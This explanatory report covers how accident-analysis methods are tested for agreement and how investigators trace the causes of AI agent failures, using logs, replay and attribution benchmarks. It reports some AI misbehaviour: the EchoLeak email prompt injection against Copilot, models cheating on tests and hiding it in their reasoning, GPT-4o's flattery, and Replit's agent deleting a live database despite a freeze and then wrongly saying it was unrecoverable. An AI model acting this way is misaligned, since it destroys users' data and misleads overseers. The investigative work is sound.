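The score here is (425 − 25) / 900, or about 0.44. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If Ana and Ben had picked their links at random, they would have shared about one, and the score would have been 0.

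The study produced these results:

| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different analysts, median hit rate | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Different analysts, median Matthews correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Same analyst after four weeks, mean hit rate | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Same analyst after four weeks, mean Matthews correlation | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

In the example, CAST's 0.49 would mean that Ana and Ben shared between five and six of their ten links, and AcciMap's 0.31 would mean that they shared fewer than four. The researchers considered a hit rate above 0.8 acceptable, and every method scored well below that.

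Analysts did not agree very well even with their own earlier work, so some of the disagreement between people may come from the difficulty of the task rather than differences of opinion. For CAST, different analysts agreed with one another about as well as individuals agreed with their own earlier work. This is less surprising given that the comparison between people used only experienced participants and only the second session, after extra training.

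Different analysts using AcciMap agreed least on how to link factors. Their median hit rate was 0.57 for placing factors on levels, but only 0.27 for linking them. Analysts can fairly easily place "Uber switched off Volvo's braking" on the company level, but a decision about responsibility also depends on what that choice led to, which analysts record as links.

### Why CAST's lead is uncertain

CAST may have scored higher partly because of how the exercise was designed. Its analysts sorted 17 factors into ready-made channels. With AcciMap, 37 factors can form 666 different pairs, which leaves far more room for disagreement. The researchers suggest that the ready-made control structure and CAST's simple categories may explain the difference.

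The lead is also less certain than the statistics make it look. The study reports 90 comparisons between analysts for each method, but the Matthews correlation between two analysts is the same in either direction, so these are 45 distinct pairs, all drawn from the same ten people. The gap between 0.49 and 0.31 is large enough to take seriously, but the test needs repeating with other analysts and accidents.

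A more basic limitation is that the researchers gave participants the contributing factors and, for CAST, the finished control structure. This helped isolate the effect of each method but removed the hardest part of an investigation. In a real investigation, an analyst might never learn that Uber had stopped using a second operator, or might leave Arizona's regulators out of the control structure. The researchers acknowledge that participants would have agreed less if they had drawn the structure themselves.

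Better training might raise agreement. Only two of the 30 participants reported medium or high expertise in CAST beforehand, and eight reported it in AcciMap. Teams might also produce more consistent results than individuals, but this is only the researchers' hypothesis.

### A ferry, a hospital and a railway

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four separate analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP, the model behind CAST. This comparison is less controlled than the tests on the Uber crash, but closer to real practice. The causes in the two STAMP studies overlapped by 65 per cent, and those in the two AcciMap studies by 38 per cent. Between the methods, the overlap was as low as 8 per cent.

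These percentages are not on the same scale as the Matthews correlation, and each method's figure comes from a single pair of studies, but agreement was again higher for the more structured method. The 8 per cent is the most worrying result, because it suggests that the choice of method can largely determine which causes a reader hears about. Some of the gap may come from how the methods describe causes. For the same lapse, an AcciMap might list "no inspection" where a STAMP analysis could list missing feedback to the inspector's manager.

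Filho and colleagues also found that the STAMP studies recommended a wider range of changes at several levels, while the AcciMap studies' recommendations concentrated on the system as a whole. An organisation could therefore get different advice about the same disaster depending on which method its consultants used.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises a healthcare test in which three teams used AcciMap on the same case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. The teams identified factors close to the patient more consistently than organisational ones. This matters because AcciMap's main attraction is that it covers the higher levels of a system.

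*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compared methods on the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in northern England, which killed one passenger. The train ran over a set of points (movable rails that switch trains between tracks) whose supporting bars had failed. A local manager had volunteered to do an inspection that should have detected the damage, but forgot to inspect the points, and the records wrongly showed the job as done.

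Underwood and Waterson analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and a model that Australian transport investigators use. Like HFACS, the Australian model is based on Reason's work, which some critics dismiss as an outdated, sequential view of accidents. Underwood and Waterson found that all three took a systems approach. Findings were more concise in AcciMap and the Australian model, while STAMP reflected systems theory more clearly. The comparison did not measure agreement between analysts, but it is a reason not to dismiss an older method just because critics call it sequential.

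### Agreement, accuracy and prevention

Analysts can agree and still be wrong. For example, analysts working from Stanton's early facts could all have agreed that poor street lighting helped cause the crash. Researchers therefore also test validity by comparing analysts' answers with a reference.

In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared participants' AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet analyses with one by experts. The three methods had similar, moderate scores for accuracy, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. Analysts using CAST agreed with each other more than those using the other methods, but their analyses were not clearly more accurate.

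The reference was itself an analysis, so the scores measure how closely participants matched the experts, not whether the experts were right. Investigators have a better reference for some questions. They can check a claim about Volvo's braking against a simulation or a track test, as they did after the Uber crash, but they have no similar way to check whether a stronger safety culture would have kept the operator's eyes on the road.

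None of these studies measured whether one method prevents more accidents than another. To find out, researchers would have to spend many years counting accidents at many organisations that use different methods, because serious accidents are rare and organisations differ in many other ways. A more practical study might count how many recommendations organisations carried out and check whether each one removed the hazard. That would be more useful to a safety manager than another expert rating of how easy the diagrams are to draw.

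Large language models might help analysts agree. The 2023 study suggested that they could propose links between factors, but noted that nobody had yet tested this. Researchers could test it by repeating the workshop exercise with several models in place of the ten analysts. They would also need to check the links against physical or recorded evidence, because a model could produce the same wrong links every time.

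The tests do not settle the choice between linear and systems-theoretic methods either. The Queensland study included no fault trees or Why-Because graphs, so its poor scores for AcciMap and CAST do not show that linear methods would have done better. A fair test would give both groups the raw evidence from one accident and let them choose the facts themselves. Until somebody runs one, an organisation that plans to act on an analysis, especially by disciplining someone, would do well to commission two independent analyses and examine where they differ.

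## What can fail in an AI agent, and what records show it

AI agents mostly damage data and online services rather than people, but investigators still have to separate what the machine did from what the people around it did. An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes text as input and generates more text. The scaffold is the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Tools let the agent act, for example by running code or changing a database. People choose the tools and permissions, write the instructions and sometimes approve individual actions.

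Suppose an online shop asks an agent to delete test orders from its database, and the agent also deletes 300 real ones. Any of these parts could have contributed:

| Part | What might have gone wrong | Record that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It treated every order without a delivery date as a test | The text it received, its written reasoning and the command it issued |
| Scaffold | It cut a long list short, so the model never saw that some orders were paid | Logs of what entered and left the scaffold |
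| Tool | The database returned out-of-date records | The tool's responses, errors and state at the time |
| Setup | The owner gave the agent permission to delete live orders | Permission settings and their history |
| Operator | An employee approved the deletion without reading it | An approval log showing what was on the screen and for how long |

Most failures in an AI agent fit the categories used for guns and robots. A scaffold that cuts a list short has an ordinary software fault, and an engineer can find the line of code that causes it. A failed server is a hardware fault. The owner's choice of permissions is part of setup, like the bypassed switch on the robot's gate. The model is the hardest part to classify.

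### Why a model is not like other software

GAO could find the Patriot's clock error in the code and calculate its effect. A model's behaviour comes instead from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good enough on a large set of examples. No line of code defines a test order, so an investigator cannot point to a faulty line. Often no written requirement covers the exact situation either, so it is hard to say whether the model was faulty or the instructions were vague.

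The same input can also produce different outputs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, chance, the environment or some combination. This makes reproducing the failure, one of the best tests for ordinary software, less reliable. If the shop's agent deletes real orders in one run out of 50, an investigator who repeats the task ten times has an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. The investigator would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure.

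Huo and colleagues note that an agent often takes more than 40 steps to fix a software bug, and that a mistake in the first step may become visible only at the end. They recommend diagnosing failures from the trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and results.

Finally, the vendor can change the model after the incident, sometimes overnight and for every customer at once. If the shop's agent then handles the orders correctly, the vendor may simply have fixed the problem.

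### A framework for causes and records

In August 2025, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a way to trace these failures. They drew on methods for analysing human error, such as HFACS, and sorted causes into three classes:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the scaffold and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.
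- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use. The task may be unclear, a tool may be unavailable or too powerful, or a web page may contain false information or hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The label describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but the framework treats them as results of the other two classes. So an investigator who finds that the shop's agent misunderstood the orders still has to find out why, just as they would after finding "human error" in a factory.

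Even the developer may be unable to identify the cause of a failure. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem together.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. The scaffold failed to filter the email, and Copilot's access to the inbox exposed it to the attack. But the public record does not show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These would be different defects, and fixing one might not fix the other.

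The framework has no category for failures of human supervision. It lists excessive permissions among the problems with tools, but it does not cover an employee who approves a deletion too quickly or a manager who drops the requirement for a second reviewer. Ezell and colleagues also recommend putting an ambiguous factor in whichever class best helps to identify a remedy. This is sensible for prevention, but it means that the number of factors in each class is not a sound measure of responsibility.

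The more immediately useful part is the list of records that developers and deploying organisations should keep:

| Records | Examples | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Every input and output of the model and each part of the scaffold, with times | Whether something changed or went missing between the user, the model and the tools |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, training methods and a log of changes | Whether an update introduced the problem, and how to reconstruct the run |
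| Tool information | Attempted actions, errors, the tool's state before and after, and how the agent got access | Whether a tool malfunctioned, and whose credentials the agent used |

Not all of this belongs in a public report, because prompts can contain personal data and system documents can contain trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing redacted logs and keeping the complete ones for investigators, which only works if the logs still exist. In 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. A shop that noticed its missing orders after two months might find that the vendor had deleted the logs under an ordinary privacy policy.

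### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators of human error have nothing quite like this; the operator in the Uber car, for example, left no running commentary. An agent's reasoning may contain an explicit false assumption, such as that orders without a delivery date are tests. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning clearly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

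But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Training can make this worse, since the same OpenAI research found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. A trace that shows no sign of a problem is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong with the model.

Investigators can check the agent's reasoning against other evidence, as they would a witness's statement. If the agent wrote that delivery dates were missing, they can add the dates, replay the run and see whether it still deletes the orders.

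An agent's later explanation is even weaker evidence. The model generates it in reply to a question, often from someone who has already called the result a disaster, and it may only be a plausible continuation of the conversation.

### Why so few failures count as mixed

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, classified 1,593 records of agent failures. They took 397 from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs. In October 2026 they reported these totals:

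| Label | Meaning | Papers | GitHub | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | The agent did something avoidable | 271 | 618 | 889 (56%) |
| Non-agentic | The cause was outside the agent's control | 100 | 568 | 668 (42%) |
| Mixed | Both contributed, or the evidence did not favour either | 26 | 10 | 36 (2%) |

The same symptom can fall under any of the three labels. A failed tool call is an agentic failure if the agent invented an argument, and a non-agentic one if the request was valid but the service was down. It may be mixed if the service returned a garbled response and the agent did not check it.

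Only 2 per cent of the records are mixed, even though almost every gun, robot or car accident examined so far had several kinds of cause. The method explains much of the difference. Before anyone assigned labels, a language model split each GitHub discussion into steps with one fault each, and people checked the divisions. Of the 467 discussions and proposed fixes that contained a failure, 301 produced more than one record. The shop's accident could therefore become two records, an agentic one for the model's mistake and a non-agentic one for the database's old data. The coding rules also reserved "mixed" for cases where both sides clearly mattered or neither dominated.

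A second person independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and agreed fairly well with the original labels on where responsibility lay (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is weak evidence about the mixed category, because only ten of the 1,196 records were mixed and a typical sample of 150 would contain about one.

Some everyday failures probably have a single source. A service can go down even if the agent made no bad decision, but a serious accident usually requires several safeguards to fail. A better test would be to count how many of the 467 discussions contain both an agentic and a non-agentic record.

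The label also does not determine where to make the repair. Li and colleagues looked at 50 failures of one common type, which occurred while an agent was carrying out an action, and found a visible fix for 17. Programmers fixed all ten non-agentic failures outside the agent. Of the seven agentic ones, they fixed four in the agent and three through configuration, the surrounding framework or documentation. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that changing the setup may be the best response to a model's mistake.

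Li and colleagues warn against reading any of these counts as incidence rates, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents are to blame for 56 per cent of their failures. Programmers are more likely to report a broken connection than a flaw in an agent's reasoning, because the broken connection is easier to see. Papers have their own biases, and a language model helped to label the records taken from them.

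### Replit's deleted database

Replit is a service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction many times, eleven of them in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that after the deletion the agent said the data could not be restored, but that Lemkin recovered it manually.

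The case for blaming the model is that it issued a destructive command despite a clear instruction. According to SaaStr, this happened after some database queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The agent gave this widely quoted explanation after the event, so it is not a record of what happened.

The evidence about permissions is much stronger, because it comes from Replit itself. In a blog post listed by PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data, so the agent could reach the live data whenever it worked on the app. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and SaaStr says nobody could have enforced it within Replit's design. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never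 be possible" and began separating the databases. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database.

Separate databases would have protected the data whatever made the model issue the command, like a working end-stop on the Lohatlha gun.

Lemkin was also supervising the agent. SaaStr asks whether the shared database was "our fault" and replies that it had never imagined such an arrangement. That seems a fair defence for a customer of a service aimed at non-programmers. The Stack criticises Lemkin for believing that the data was lost even though Replit's quick-start guide described how to restore it. This criticism is reasonable, but it does not help explain the deletion.

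SaaStr calls the agent's false statement about recovery a lie, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation. Ezell and colleagues would class this lack of access as a contextual factor. To remedy it, Replit gave the agent access to the documentation.

It is not known whether the freeze instruction was still in the text that reached the model. In a long conversation, a scaffold may shorten or drop earlier messages to make room for new ones. If the scaffold had removed the instruction, the scaffold was at fault; otherwise, the model disregarded it. The activity log would show which happened, but The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Masad promised a postmortem, according to NDTV, but Replit does not appear to have published one.

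The AI Incident Database's automatic classification of *Incident 1152* lists "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause, based on five press reports. This accurately describes the coverage but leaves out the incident's best-documented cause, the shared database.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage in mainland China affected Cost Explorer, the tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage had lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon responded publicly, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

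The two accounts conflict less than this suggests. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, but told the Financial Times that its involvement was a "coincidence". Each of the main explanations has some support:

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Kiro reportedly chose to delete the environment | The trajectory, including the task and any alternatives Kiro considered |
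| Permission | Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and employees say Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | The role's settings and who had changed them |
| Supervision | Employees say the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Approval logs, and whether anyone saw the command before it ran |

Amazon argues that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual action. The misconfigured role would have allowed any tool or person using it to delete the environment, but the AI still had to choose to do so. The outage would not have happened with a narrower role or a different choice, so both the role and the choice were but-for causes. The AI's involvement was a coincidence only if an engineer with the same role and task would probably have deleted the environment too. That seems unlikely for an experienced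 engineer, but nobody can judge it properly without knowing the task. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though this does not show that they aren't.

The phrase "user error" also covers several acts. Amazon says Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. If the engineer approved the deletion, the operator made a mistake. If somebody had turned off the authorisation requests, the mistake was in the setup. If the engineer's role was broader than expected, the person who defined the role may be more responsible than the engineer who used it.

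There is reason for some caution about both accounts. The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, and some employees it spoke to doubted the value of AI tools. Amazon makes Kiro, sells it to customers and employs the engineers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product. Outsiders also cannot read Amazon's internal postmortem. The newspaper and Amazon also disagree about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

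After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This suggests that Amazon considered the lack of a second reviewer worth correcting, whoever or whatever made the original mistake. Adding a safeguard is not an admission of fault, and ICAO's rules on aircraft accidents include the same principle.

Amazon's retail business was less defensive about a different set of outages. The contributing factors listed in a briefing note for a March 2026 meeting included new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone quickly deleted the reference to AI. The note is not evidence about Kiro, but its wording is consistent with an AI tool and weak human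 safeguards both contributing to the same outage.

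## Finding the decisive step by replaying an agent's run

Even with an agent's full trajectory, an investigator has to work out which of its dozens of steps caused the failure. The Who&When benchmark, published in May 2025, tests how well language models can do this by reading logs. It contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. For each run, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The models' best scores were 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and only 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

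### Reading the log

Scores have risen since then. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, or from the failed task if nobody complained, and traces the error backwards. A language model gives each suspicious step a role. In one example, an agent assumes a parameter is 40 without checking (the origin), uses the number in a calculation (propagation) and shows the user a wrong result (manifestation). The user then points out that the value in the configuration is 42. SIRCA estimates which repairs would break the path from the origin to the complaint, without running them. It found the decisive step in 44 per cent of Who&When's 126 shorter runs and in 22 to 31 per cent of the 58 longer ones, depending on the model. In a separate set of 50 telecommunications runs, only about a fifth of the steps it named were among the root causes that people had marked.

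Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several defensible causes, and that models score badly largely because benchmarks accept only one. This is plausible, since trained accident analysts also disagreed about the Uber crash.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputed labels by creating failures on purpose. It replays successful runs exactly up to a chosen point, injects an error and lets the agent continue. It keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failures with a known decisive step. Scores are much higher on this benchmark. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model with no training on the benchmark, finds the step in 62 per cent of the text runs tested in *RecordRoute* (2026), but gets the agent, the step and the type of error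 all right in only 16 per cent.

However, superficial cues in the text can reveal an injected error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs in which an agent played a text game. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8 per cent of them. A simple classifier found it in all 311 by looking at the words of each step, without comparing steps. The agent's written reasoning also stopped straight after the error in all but one run. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

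A high score on injected errors is weak evidence that a tool can diagnose a real failure. On another benchmark, which mixes injected errors with agents' own mistakes, a similar classifier found 66 per cent of the injected errors but only 20 per cent of the agents' own mistakes. GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the injected errors and 55 per cent of the agents' own.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, raise the more basic objection that a label read off a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Their example is a collection of attacks on agents, in which about 85 per cent of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service. That figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 225 of the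 266 tasks they had classified, also 85 per cent, delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

### Freezing the run and changing one step

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly. Suppose the online shop's agent wrote "orders without a delivery date are tests" and then deleted 300 real orders. An investigator who suspects that sentence could proceed as follows:

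1. Restore everything to the moment before the agent wrote it, including the model's text, the database and any random-number generators.
2. Change one thing, for example by replacing the sentence with "only orders marked as tests are tests".
3. Let the agent continue by itself, and repeat this many times.
4. Run it equally often from the same point with nothing changed.
5. Compare the failure rates.

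If 18 of 20 unchanged runs delete real orders but only 3 of 20 changed runs do, the change has lowered the failure rate by 75 percentage points. Without the unchanged runs, the investigator would credit the new sentence with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes five kinds of change. Applied to the shop, they would look like this:

| What the investigator changes | Example | What the result helps to show |
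|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the model chooses again | The model repeats its decision from the same text | How much the outcome depended on that decision |
| The agent's action | It counts the paid orders before deleting anything | Whether a different action would have prevented the loss |
| A tool's response | The database returns current records | Whether the old data contributed |
| The earlier text | The model sees the part of the list that the scaffold cut | Whether the scaffold contributed |
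| The model | A different model takes over | Whether the failure is specific to the first model |

In the first kind of change, the model chooses again not only at the selected step but also at every later one. Suppose the agent opens the order list, decides which orders are tests and then deletes them. Rerunning from the first step may prevent the failure only because the agent gets another chance to decide which orders are tests. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. In the shop this would be the decision about which orders are tests, because by the time the agent issues the delete command, the mistake is already in the text it is working from.

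### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to compare how well models diagnose failed runs. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where small models handled refunds, product recalls and stock. From these runs they selected 62 failures that recurred reliably, averaging 66 steps each. The model being tested reads the whole failed run, picks one step and supplies one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times. The diagnosis's score is the agent's success rate in these continuations minus its success rate in five continuations with the original action.

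The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The control runs were very important because agents restarted at a random step with their original action succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time.

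In one failure, the agent sent a customer an incorrect email about compensation. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five with the original. Two other models made the agent look up an order again nine steps earlier, which worked three times out of five. Another model changed the refund just before the email. The agent then failed every time, although it succeeded in three of five attempts with the original refund. A lenient benchmark might still have counted this last diagnosis as nearly right, because it was only one step away from the most popular answer.

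Agreement with other investigators was also a poor guide to whether a model's repairs worked. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87 per cent of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth on repairs. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 per cent of them.

Replay also removes the shortcut of always naming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite a finding from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) that this guess is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on some existing test sets. In ReplayRCA, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from 45.2 points to 28.1.

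Developers can also use replay to train models that find the decisive step. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures that its developers labelled by replaying runs and injecting faults. It outperformed much larger models on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. Its training labels have an advantage over labels based on someone's reading of the log because they come from testing what changes the outcome, although injected faults can still carry the giveaways that Xu and Gao found.

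### Actual cause and responsibility scores

Replay can also handle cases where the but-for test gives the wrong answer. Suppose the shop has a nightly cleanup script that would have deleted the same 300 orders an hour later. The agent clearly deleted the orders, but its deletion fails the but-for test because they would have disappeared anyway.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2005 that handles such cases. The suspected cause and the harm must both have occurred. The harm must also depend on the suspected cause once certain other facts are set in place, and the definition limits how this is done so that an investigator can't invent an arbitrary story. The cause must include nothing unnecessary. In the shop, the script found nothing to delete that night. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the agent's deletion,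 the orders survive, so the deletion was an actual cause. Someone replaying the run can make this comparison by switching off the script, whereas lawyers have to imagine it.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, cite this definition as the inspiration for a simpler score. For each step *i* in a failed run, a language model proposes *K* small corrections, and the step's responsibility is:

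R(i) = 1 if at least one of the K corrections turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise

The score uses three attempts (K = 3) and amounts to a but-for test, because it does not hold other facts fixed. It would miss the agent's deletion if the cleanup script ran in every replay.

It can also blame a step that did not cause the failure. If an agent recovers by luck in a fifth of its reruns, three attempts at correcting an irrelevant step have a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of at least one success. Subtracting the success rate of unchanged runs, as ReplayRCA does, would reduce this problem.

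Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent. But they could fully re-execute runs only on a programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of the repairs. (The passes and failures they list for that benchmark add up to 1,011, more than the stated total of 947.) For the other 354, which involved mathematics, web search and medical questions, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked, so these repairs are closer to SIRCA's estimates than to a replay.

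### Dividing a failure between steps

A yes-or-no score cannot show how much each step contributed when two steps cause a failure together. Shah uses the Shapley value for this, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For a run with *n* steps, the share of step *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other steps. *v(S)* is the probability of failure when the steps in *S* keep their recorded actions and the model chooses again at all the others. The second bracket is the extra risk from also keeping step *i*'s recorded action. The first bracket weights each set so that φᵢ is the average extra risk over every order in which the investigator could restore the recorded actions.

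Shah tested the method on an artificial run with a known answer. It fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. Shah gives the total effect as 1 − q² = 0.91, where *q* is the chance that a step goes wrong when the model chooses again, so *q* must be 0.3. The probabilities of failure are then:

| Steps that keep their recorded mistakes | Probability of failure |
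|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.3 |
| Second only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Restoring the first mistake while the second step is still open adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 to the risk. Restoring it when the second mistake is already in place adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The first step's share is the average of the two, 0.455, and the second step's share is the same by symmetry. Shah's program came close, estimating 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third.

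Testing one step at a time is misleading here. Rerunning from the first step lowers the risk of failure from 1 to 0.09, and rerunning from the second lowers it to 0.3. Those reductions add up to 1.61, which is more than the original risk. Looking only for the point of commitment would identify the second step and miss that the first was just as necessary.

Shapley shares depend on how the scaffold divides the run into steps, so they are less objective than they look. If it had recorded the second decision as two steps, each equally likely to go wrong and both necessary for the failure, the first step's share would drop from a half to a third, although that step would be unchanged. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of steps. A run of 66 steps has about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible sets, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders. The published validation covers only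 artificial runs, and the demonstrations use simulated tools, so it is unclear how stable the shares would be for a real incident.

### Separating the model from its instructions and tools

An engineer deciding what to repair may care more about which part of the system failed than about which step went wrong. The closest match to dividing blame for an accident between hardware, software and setup comes from customer service. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery company Keeta investigates conversations in which its support agent made a mistake. An outside AI model inspects the conversations, and an independent reviewer must confirm each failure before anybody looks for its cause.

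Where feasible, the investigation then replays the conversation and varies the model, its written instructions and its tools separately. Each cause leads to a different repair:

| Cause in CARE | Evidence | Repair | Closest category for a gun or robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The same bad decision recurs with the same text and working tools | Retrain the model | Software fault, but with no faulty line to find |
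| Instructions | They are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite them | Setup |
| Tools, scaffold or routing | Data has the wrong format, or a request goes to the wrong place | Fix the code | Software fault |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service | Hardware fault, though software can cause these too |
| Inspection | The evidence does not support the verdict | Discard the verdict and correct the inspector | An investigator's mistake |

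If the replays cannot isolate one cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". This is useful because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a change to the instructions shortly before a failure does not prove that it caused the failure, and training a model on a fault that was not its own would teach it to work around a broken tool.

An invented set of results for the shop shows why the label is necessary. Suppose an investigator replays the deletion 50 times with each combination of model and instructions:

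| | Original instructions | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 40 failures | 2 failures |
| **Different model** | 3 failures | 1 failure |

Changing either the model or the instructions prevents nearly all the failures, so both were but-for causes. More replays would make the figures more precise but would not show which cause matters more. That depends on a judgment about how clear instructions should be and how much ambiguity a model should handle.

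When a conversation has several defects and the earliest is in a tool or another component, CARE sends the case to the people who repair that component, even if the model made mistakes later. This makes sense for training, since the later decisions relied on corrupted information. As a way of assigning responsibility, it would understate the model's share of the blame, because an agent that receives obviously outdated records and deletes orders without checking them has also made a mistake.

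Over five rounds of repair and retraining, the proportion of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the commercial model Keeta wanted to replace, it was 4.60 per cent. These are good results for the process as a whole, but they do not measure how often it identified the right cause, because retraining could have helped even if some of the labels were wrong. Keeta could check this by planting known faults in the instructions and tools and counting how many the investigation assigns correctly.

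### Limits of replay

A step where a repair works may not be where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund could each rescue the run, and ReplayRCA would accept either. In SIRCA's terms, step 5 is the origin and step 40 is where the error shows. A company that wants to prevent similar mistakes would probably learn more from step 5, but replay scores alone do not identify it as the origin. Some failures also have no single repair. All 13 models failed to fix the same five of the 62 failures, possibly because these combined several independent mistakes.

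Restoring the outside world to its earlier state is harder still, because an agent may have sent an email, paid a supplier or read a web page that has since changed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing services limit what investigators can reconstruct from text alone. Investigators can use a service's recorded responses only until a changed step leads the agent to make a request it didn't make before. A hosted model can also respond differently to the same text, even on its least random setting.

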